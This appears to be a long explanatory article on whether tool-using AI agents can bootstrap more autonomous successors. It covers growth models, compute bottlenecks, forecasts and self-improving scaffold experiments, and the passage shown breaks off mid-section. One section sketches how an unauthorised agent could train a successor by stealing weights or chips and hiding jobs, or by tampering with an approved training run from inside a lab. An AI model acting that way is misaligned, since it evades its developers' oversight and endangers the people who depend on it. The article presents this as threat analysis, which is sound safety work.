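# Can capable language models with tools bootstrap more autonomous successor systems?

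## What it means for one AI system to help build the next

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers can connect one to tools, such as a browser or a terminal for running code, and let it act in a loop, reading the result of each step before taking another. The combined system is called an agent. Agents now do part of the engineering at the companies that develop AI, so one generation of AI systems helps build the next. A successor system is any later AI system that an earlier one helped to build. Bootstrapping also requires each generation to be able to do more of the building than the one before it.

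The limiting case is recursive self-improvement, which Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines as an AI system creating a better one, which creates a better one still, and so on. People use the term for processes of very different strength. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, presents both alongside definitions going back to 1965.

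The feedback loop does not need a single program that rewrites its own code. It can run through agents, people, automated tests and computer hardware together, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The improvements from one cycle must raise the capacity for further improvement, and a growing share of AI labour does not by itself show that they do. Observers of the same laboratories therefore disagree. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some see today's AI-assisted research as the early stages of a feedback loop, while others see only tools inside workflows that people drive.

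### Early history

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, made the founding argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His argument assumes a machine that already surpasses its makers, so it leaves open how far a weaker system could get by working alongside people on parts of the job.

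Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned the idea into an engineering concept called "seed AI", which Cunningham traces to a 2007 publication. A seed AI is designed to understand and modify itself, and Yudkowsky expected true recursive self-improvement only after it had reached significant general intelligence. Language models, by contrast, acquired the skill needed to write a training program as a by-product of training on huge amounts of text and code.

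In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that this line of thought assumed agents where tools would do. A map application displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. He argued that advanced AI could work the same way and would be safer if it did. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, replied in 2016 that tools tend to become agents. His commercial argument was that a system that acts is worth more than one that waits for a person to approve each step. His technical argument was that a system that chooses its own data, experiments and computations should learn better than one that takes what it is given. The technical argument bears on successor systems because AI research largely consists of choosing data and experiments. Companies have since put text predictors in loops with tools because customers wanted work done, which supports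 the commercial argument.

In a 2023 essay for *Time*, the physicist Max Tegmark listed things not to do with powerful AI. They included connecting it to the internet, giving it a public API (an interface that lets outsiders send requests to a model without having a copy of it), and teaching it to code, which he thought would make recursive self-improvement easier. The industry had already done all of these.

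### What an agent can change

The smallest kind of change affects only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The agent rewrites a prompt, adds a tool, or changes the order in which the system plans and checks its work. These edits require few resources, take effect at once, and don't need access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers on software agents now apply the term recursive self-improvement to such loops even when the model stays frozen. Recursive self-improvement in this sense is a much weaker claim than Good's. A better scaffold can bring out ability that a model already has, for instance by making it run its tests before reporting a job as finished, but the same frozen model also has to generate the ideas for the next scaffold.

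Post-training changes the weights of a model that has already been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning. Developers train the model further so that it follows instructions, reasons at length or acts as an agent. They may show it worked examples, or let it attempt tasks and reward successful attempts. An agent that post-trains models well can directly affect how autonomous its successor will be, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

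An AI system can also help build the next one by improving the training code and how it uses hardware. Suppose an agent rewrites a routine so that every training run takes 20% less time on the same chips. This doesn't itself make any model more capable, but the laboratory can now run five experiments in the time it used to need for four. How much that helps depends on who chooses the experiments.

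The largest thing an AI system could help build is a new model trained from scratch. This involves settling the design, assembling the text and code, keeping thousands of chips working for weeks or months, and post-training the result. Claims that an AI system could build its own successor, in the strict sense, are about this job. Success with scaffolds or small post-training runs is weak evidence for such claims, partly because mistakes are so expensive to find at this scale. A team can repeat an afternoon's run ten times to see which setting was wrong, but not a run that occupies a data centre for months.

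### One small post-training run

Suppose that an agent has the job of turning a small pretrained model into one that repairs short broken programs.

The agent starts by downloading an open-weight base model, one whose weights anyone can copy and train further, with perhaps three billion weights. At this stage the model just continues the text it is given, so if it is shown a broken program, it may well write more broken code rather than fixing it.

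Next, the agent needs training data, in this case a few thousand broken programs, each paired with a correct repair. The Belfer Center's glossary defines instruction tuning as training on many examples of tasks and correct responses. The agent can collect the pairs from public code, write them itself, or request them from a stronger model through an API, which is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. It also has to keep some problems out of the training set for the test.

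The training script feeds in the examples and measures how much probability the model gives to each correct repair. For a problem x with a repair made up of the tokens (word fragments) y₁ to yₙ, the usual loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. The loss is high when the model finds the right answer improbable. After each batch the script moves the weights a little way downhill, θ ← θ − η∇L, with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. Too large a step wrecks what the model learned in pretraining, and too small a step changes almost nothing.

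All this needs computing power. A model with three billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but ordinary training methods also store gradients and running averages, which brings the total to around 16 bytes per weight, or 48 gigabytes. A single data-centre chip can hold that. The agent has to obtain the chip, start the job and notice if it crashes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and at 35% of those that involve launching them.

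For the test, the agent runs the new model on the problems it set aside and counts the repairs that work. A computer can check the repairs, but deciding what is worth testing is harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

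In the last step, revision, the agent reads the failures, guesses at a cause (such as too few examples of one kind of bug), changes the data or the settings, and trains again. This step requires most of the research judgement in the exercise. Even if the resulting small model repairs programs well, it may not be able to build a successor by carrying out the six steps that produced it.

Different restrictions would affect this process at different points. A limit on training data can mean withholding examples the successor needs or removing machine learning material from the builder's own training data. The table covers both, and its entries are inferred from how the run works, without considering evidence of how well such limits hold.

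| Step | Limits on training data | Limits on code and tools | Limits on API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Little effect once weights are public | No download without network or file access | No effect on open weights; closes off hosted models that customers can fine-tune |
| Data | Fewer examples to copy, so the agent must write its own | No web collection, no scripts for cleaning | No stronger model to write or grade examples |
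| Training script | A builder with no machine-learning text in its training probably writes worse scripts | The agent can propose a script, but a person must run it | An outsider loses a hosted agent and falls back on an open-weight one |
| Computing power | No direct effect | No run without credentials for the hardware | Little effect, unless the provider also hosts the training |
| Test | Fewer ready-made problems with known answers | No automatic checking | No stronger model as a judge |
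| Revision | Weaker diagnosis of what went wrong | No access to logs, no second run | Each round needs new requests, which a provider can limit or refuse |

### Who is doing the building

How much each of these limits matters depends on who is doing the work. A company that uses its own agents already has the weights, code and chips, so closing its public API would barely affect its internal research. People still decide what the agents work on. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR concluded after an 11-week investigation of Anthropic that researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants. Outsiders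 can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Outsiders such as a university group or a start-up can use an API to build new scaffolds around a strong model and collect its outputs for distillation, but the provider can see the traffic and cut it off. If the model's weights are open, outsiders can post-train it freely and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Money is then the main limit, and it rules out most attempts to pretrain a competitor to the leading models.

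An agent acting without permission would have no budget, so to train its own successor it would have to copy or download weights, get chips by theft or deception, and keep a job running unnoticed for hours or days. Several autonomous agents were behind hacking incidents in 2026, according to The Indian Express, but training a successor would take more than breaking into a computer. An agent inside a laboratory could take fewer steps by tampering with the data or code of a run that people had already approved. Sarma and colleagues observe that internal research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems.

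### Capability, autonomy and the time horizon

Capability is how well a system does the tasks it receives, and autonomy is how little it needs people to choose tasks, check steps or repair mistakes. The two often increase together, but one can increase without the other. A model may improve at mathematics and still lose track of what it is doing in a long project, while a new scaffold can let an unchanged model work for longer without help.

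The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Cunningham, has proposed milestones for the autonomy of a whole field. At "adequacy", AI systems can just barely keep the field producing without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up progress. If no disclosed system sets a research agenda, there is no public case that frontier AI research has reached even adequacy.

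For individual models the usual yardstick is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then asked how long a task could be before AI models failed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

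p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks lengthen. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter. For building a successor the stricter figure is the more telling. Ten steps in a row that each succeed four times in five, with no one to catch errors, all succeed about one time in nine.

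The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours) and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, taken from METR's data file in October. In May, METR added a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

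A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR warns that it does not mean the agent can work alone for 12 hours; agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times come from skilled contractors new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows the code. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

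The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and METR (2026), using a larger set of tasks, estimated 131 days since 2023. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

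*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's next update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, models keep improving at some kinds of work but remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

Measurements of work inside AI companies give lower numbers still. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is a few hours at most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons he compares these with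 are 33 to 41 times longer, but they are extrapolated from a general capability index, so the extrapolation may explain part of the gap. Company tasks also involve half-stated aims and unfamiliar code, which METR's tasks leave out by design. An agent that helps to build a successor has to cope with both, so the company figures are the better guide for that purpose.

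## Theory: when AI help with AI research compounds and when it stalls

A time horizon describes what one model can do, so even a steep rise in time horizons does not show whether each generation of AI makes the next one arrive sooner. I. J. Good assumed that it does in his argument for an intelligence explosion. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress can slow down even after machines do all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough or if some other input to research stays scarce.

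### The growth model

Most of the theory builds on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work a laboratory gets out of a fixed stock of chips. The growth rate of A is then

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplication. Teams that work in parallel sometimes find the same thing, so λ is usually below one, and twice the effort brings less than twice the speed. The exponent β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, an easy gain that developers could make only once.

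When people do all the research, the term A^(−β) slows growth unless companies keep hiring. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have kept up steady progress only by putting ever more effort into research. When AI does the research, research effort R depends on A, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In the simplest case, R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and whether growth speeds up depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above one, growth speeds up as the software improves, but if r is below one, growth slows down even though AI does all the research.

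Each doubling of A takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and r = 1.2, the factor is about 0.87. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take just under six years and make the software about a thousand times better, and the eleventh takes three months. With β = 1 and r = 0.7, the factor is about 1.23. If the first doubling again takes a year, the first ten take about thirty years and the eleventh takes eight. These cases are stylised, since r = 1.2 with β = 1 requires λ above one. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which allows for duplication, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before.

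When r is below one, progress can still speed up a lot, but only temporarily. Suppose that automation suddenly raises research effort tenfold, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1. The growth rate jumps by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, then declines as the easy ideas run out. By the time it has fallen back to its old level, the software is about 215 times better. If software had been getting twice as good each year, this improvement would take a little under four years instead of nearly eight.

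In theory, the doublings at r = 1.2 shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into less than eight years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such runaway growth is harder to reach than models of this kind suggest, because they neglect the time each round of improvement takes. Unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. A round of scaffold edits takes far less time than a pretraining run, but it leaves the model itself unchanged.

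### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ or β directly. But if software has been improving at a steady rate, dividing its growth rate by the growth rate of research effort gives r. This ratio is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles.

Tadepalli measures the first growth rate mainly by how fast the computing power needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has fallen. Tadepalli averages this with three estimates based on training. The second rate is the growth of staff at leading laboratories. In logarithmic terms the two rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives an r of 1.07. The table compares this with the other published estimates that Tadepalli collects, including one from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies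 the transition to advanced AI.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Several areas of software (Forethought) | none given | 1–4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

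Most of these ranges include values both above and below one, so they are consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle. Chess and vision are also only stand-ins for language models. The language-model estimate is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion, but it depends on how fast software has improved, which researchers disagree about widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress from 1.5-fold, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a model. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.4 using the lowest estimate and about 2.1 using the highest.

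These numbers also come from years when people had nearly all the ideas. Applying them to automated research assumes that extra AI effort runs into the same duplication and the same exhausted ideas as extra human effort. A million copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people with different training and tastes do, but they might also share results faster. There is no historical evidence on either point.

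### Work that AI does not speed up

The growth model treats research as one kind of work, but agents speed up some parts of it far more than others. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project and an agent makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 64% of its original time, 4% for coding and 60% for everything else, so it goes about 1.56 times faster. Instant coding would raise this only to about 1.67. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. For the whole project to go ten times faster, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, including much of the research judgement that agents still often lack.

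The calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same. When code takes little effort to write, a team may try twenty versions of an idea instead of arguing over which is best. This would replace some judgement with trial and error, but it could also leave the team with twenty times as much code to review.

Tadepalli builds this kind of bottleneck into the growth model by splitting AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. The older model ignores this difference, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's version, a lasting acceleration with a fixed number of people and chips requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency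 improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks, because the stock of chips is fixed.

Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that research work has the same spread of task lengths as METR's test suite. On those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46% of horizon growth to better software rather than more computing power. The resulting return on capability, the equivalent of r for capability growth, is 3.45, well above the threshold of one and higher than the 1.07 for efficiency in the table.

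When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a 49% chance of an explosion, because the share depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency was the tighter limit, which held in 80% of draws, is more reliable. Still, there is some reason to doubt the capability figure, because its data come from 96 of METR's clearly specified tasks. If some research tasks are hard to automate because they are vague rather than long, longer horizons will automate less of the remaining work than the formula predicts.

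Bottlenecks can also make an acceleration temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until that part no longer matters much. For example, if the code that runs a model on its chips already reaches half of the maximum possible speed, further work can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help with such code early because it is easy to test automatically, whereas evaluating a new model design takes much longer.

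### The dispute over computing power

A laboratory needs chips to run its AI researchers and more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run the researchers, while most of the argument about whether a loop could run on software alone concerns the chips needed for testing.

In response to sceptics who point to hardware, Forethought argues that better model designs, training methods, data and scaffolds can raise performance on existing chips, so this kind of progress wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories. The sceptics reply that somebody still has to find out which ideas work, and that the decisive tests are large training runs. Even a million AI researchers couldn't test their ideas without chips for experiments. Those who expect an explosion answer that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they can think harder about which ones to run,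 design them more carefully, and learn from small models before moving to large ones.

Economists express the disagreement as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude that if σ is above one, labour can replace experiments and the condition for an explosion is still r above one. If σ is below one, a fixed supply of computing power eventually caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, in which case a constant team of human researchers could also set one off. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

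Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise relative to the price of computing power and companies shift strongly towards computing power, it must be a good substitute for labour. With computing power as the input, they obtained a σ of 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible.

As leading models grow, a useful experiment may also need more computing power. A second estimate therefore measures computing power by how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, and it puts σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The result reversed because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment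 became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power throughout. That suggests they were substituting it for researchers if the relevant price is that of computing power, but that researchers depend on it if the relevant price is that of a frontier-sized experiment.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same in every year, although the second version depends on measuring that number. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

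Other evidence gives the sceptics some support but doesn't settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The company would be unlikely to use so much computing on experiments if better planning could easily replace them. Algorithmic progress has also been faster at large scale, at about 2.5-fold a year for frontier pretraining compared with 1.5-fold for small models. Some improvements may therefore help only in larger training runs.

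Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory has more training compute. If real progress is even partly like this, small experiments are a poor guide to what large models need.

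More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which can pay for more chips and ease a shortage. This feedback loop is slower than one confined to software because it depends on construction and power supply. It also depends on politics. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*.

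### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues also try to calculate whether the feedback can already sustain itself. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI speeds up AI progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition for this is that the product of three quantities exceeds one: the return to research (the r of the growth model), how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better software.

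They use a value of one for the return to research because both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from results on many benchmarks. Judging by past models, making software 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points. For these gains to sustain themselves, the 6.5 points would have to make research 2.7 times more productive, or about 15% per point.

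The available evidence suggests that the speed-up from AI grows by less than 15% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At 15% per point, compounded, that would have produced a more than ninefold speed-up. Anthropic's engineers estimate that AI speeds them up about fourfold, or about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

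This is the most direct public attempt to test the loop. Its conclusion, that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, is reasonable but fragile, because it depends on a disputed estimate of the return to research, r, and on how far engineers overstate their own speed-up. If r is 1.89, the central estimate for language models in the table above, rather than 1, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, and the engineers' fourfold gain would pass it. If the true gain was only twofold, it amounts to about 4% per point, which is below the threshold for either value of r.

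An average over more than a year could also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point has been rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

How much autonomy successors gain would depend heavily on which capabilities were accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful elsewhere in the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones. Self-improvement could therefore be rapid but add much less autonomy, producing successors that are superb at making training runs cheaper but little better at managing a long, loosely specified project. Narrow progress might still improve broad capabilities, for instance if an AI system discovered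 a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples.

### What experts expect

Some of the people closest to the work expect much more than the calibration implies for today. In May 2026, Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He described a system that, when told to make a better version of itself, would do so completely autonomously.

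Clark's forecast is about autonomy rather than speed. A model could build its successor without human help even if r were below one, in which case each generation would take longer than the last. Clark can see internal Anthropic data that outsiders can't, but he also speaks for a company that sells AI and, as Axios points out, has built its brand on being the responsible lab.

Forecasters gave lower odds when the question was about speed. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. Effective compute combines the quantity of computing power with the efficiency of the software. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8%. Both forecasts are more than a year old and predate much of the recent growth in agents' abilities. They don't contradict Clark's,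 because a threefold acceleration could happen without a fully autonomous successor, and vice versa.

Older surveys are even harder to compare. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of the machine learning researchers in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. An intelligence explosion here meant technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years, once AI had automated most research and development. The Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and the survey predates nearly all the evidence on research agents. The survey still shows that the idea had support well beyond a few companies.

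The most prominent recent statement is GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026). Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose neural network research laid much of the foundation for today's AI, along with Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). 정 (2026) reports in the Korean article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that the 22 authors think AI could automate most months-long AI research projects within two years.

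They argue that an explosion is possible because automation could greatly increase the number of researchers. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research today. Laboratories can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would then help to build better successors. In the growth model, a thousandfold increase in research effort would at first make progress about 126 times faster if λ were 0.7, and about 32 times faster if λ were 0.5. If extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, progress would hardly speed up.

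Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that the signatories consider an explosion far from certain. They list scarce computing power, diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation and slow training runs among the things that could prevent one. Because the signatories include both academics and people who can see unpublished results from competing companies, their agreement is good evidence that informed people take the possibility seriously. It doesn't establish the unknown values of r and σ, though, and nobody has a track record of predicting when a research loop closes, because none has closed yet.

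Experts disagree as much because of how they picture research as because of how they read the data. In July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, convened researchers, officials and forecasters to discuss automated AI research. Those with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting an earlier plateau. CSET found that they often talked past each other because they had different models of how research works.

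Those who expect an explosion think that each automated task speeds up the automation of the rest. They expect initial bottlenecks to fall quickly and the gain in research productivity to grow from perhaps 20% to tenfold and far beyond. Progress could plateau early for two reasons. Automation might spread just as widely but yield too little to keep the process going (r below one). Or AI might never manage certain activities, such as devising whole research programmes, and these would hold back everything else, as in the coding example. CSET also describes an expanding pie scenario, in which people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make. Research could then move very fast with people still central to it.

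New evidence may not bring optimists and sceptics closer to agreement, because both can explain the same results. In 2025 leading models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect a quick recovery once they improved. Optimists can also see growing automation as evidence that the feedback loop is strengthening, while sceptics can reply that AI is taking over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and so is only reaching the difficult ones sooner.

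Some measurements would be harder to dismiss. For example, the expanding pie would look less likely if people at AI companies stopped finding new work for themselves as agents took over their old tasks. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast software efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how the laboratories divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They believe companies could feasibly share these figures, but they found almost no public data on spending on the computing power that runs AI researchers.

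## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own software

The growth model assumes that better AI software does more research, but it can't show whether a better agent is also better at building agents. This question is easiest to study in scaffolds, because an agent can edit its own scaffold and test the new version within hours. Several research groups have built agents that do this without changing the underlying model.

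### The loop

The agent receives a copy of its own source code and records of tasks it failed. It proposes a change, such as a tool that replaces single lines instead of overwriting whole files, and writes the code for it. A test program then scores the changed agent on a fixed set of tasks. If the score rises, the changed agent becomes the current version and proposes the next change. If not, the old version stays and proposes a different change.

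*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) set out an early form of this loop for language models. It starts from a seed improver, a short program that takes a piece of code and uses a language model to look for a better version. The program then takes its own source code as the thing to improve:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by how much it improves solutions to other tasks. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) points out that those tasks were narrow algorithmic puzzles, so the program was not a general coding agent.

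Scoring an improver this way assumes that a program good at improving other code will also be good at improving itself. The assumption is more natural for a coding agent, since editing the agent is a coding task. But in the usual tests, the agent works on a problem that someone has already described, while an agent that edits itself also has to think of a change worth making. Robeyns and colleagues found that getting the model to produce good new ideas was one of the main difficulties.

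### Two coding agents from 2025

Both of the best-known early systems used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects on GitHub. According to *UTBoost* (2025), the agent writes a patch that must make certain failing tests pass without breaking tests that passed before. Professional developers checked that each problem was clear and its tests were suitable.

Robeyns and colleagues ran their agent mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini for difficult reasoning. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its success rate on 50 of these problems rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. Much of the early gain came from faster file editing. The agent had only five minutes per problem, which probably lowered its starting score, so part of the improvement came from working around the researchers'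 time limit. The main experiment had no comparison run in which an unchanged agent made all the edits.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) included that comparison. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The system in the paper tests each change instead. It also keeps an archive of every working agent, so that later changes can build on old versions that once looked unpromising. In 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

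When the original agent made all the edits, scores rose at first but soon tapered off. This is evidence that agents that got better at coding also got better at improving agents. Removing the archive also made the results worse. Chance could explain part of these differences, because early ideas strongly influence later ones. Robeyns and colleagues saw runs get stuck on variations of a poor first idea.

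Neither agent surpassed the best human-designed systems of its time. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025.

### Gains on new tasks and with other models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their agent had merely adapted to one benchmark. The version evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The version evolved on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench Verified, from 20% to 24.5%. They also put other models into the evolved scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini scored 33% instead of 23%, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% instead of 19%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold because the crude software limited both models, which left a lot of room for improvement through rewriting.

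The test of AIDE² in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to successor systems, because its tasks come from AI research and development, such as training models, designing algorithms and improving other agents' scaffolds. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the rewrites. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. Its average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a production agent that the researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed over two years.

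They then tested the agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites. Higher is better in every row.

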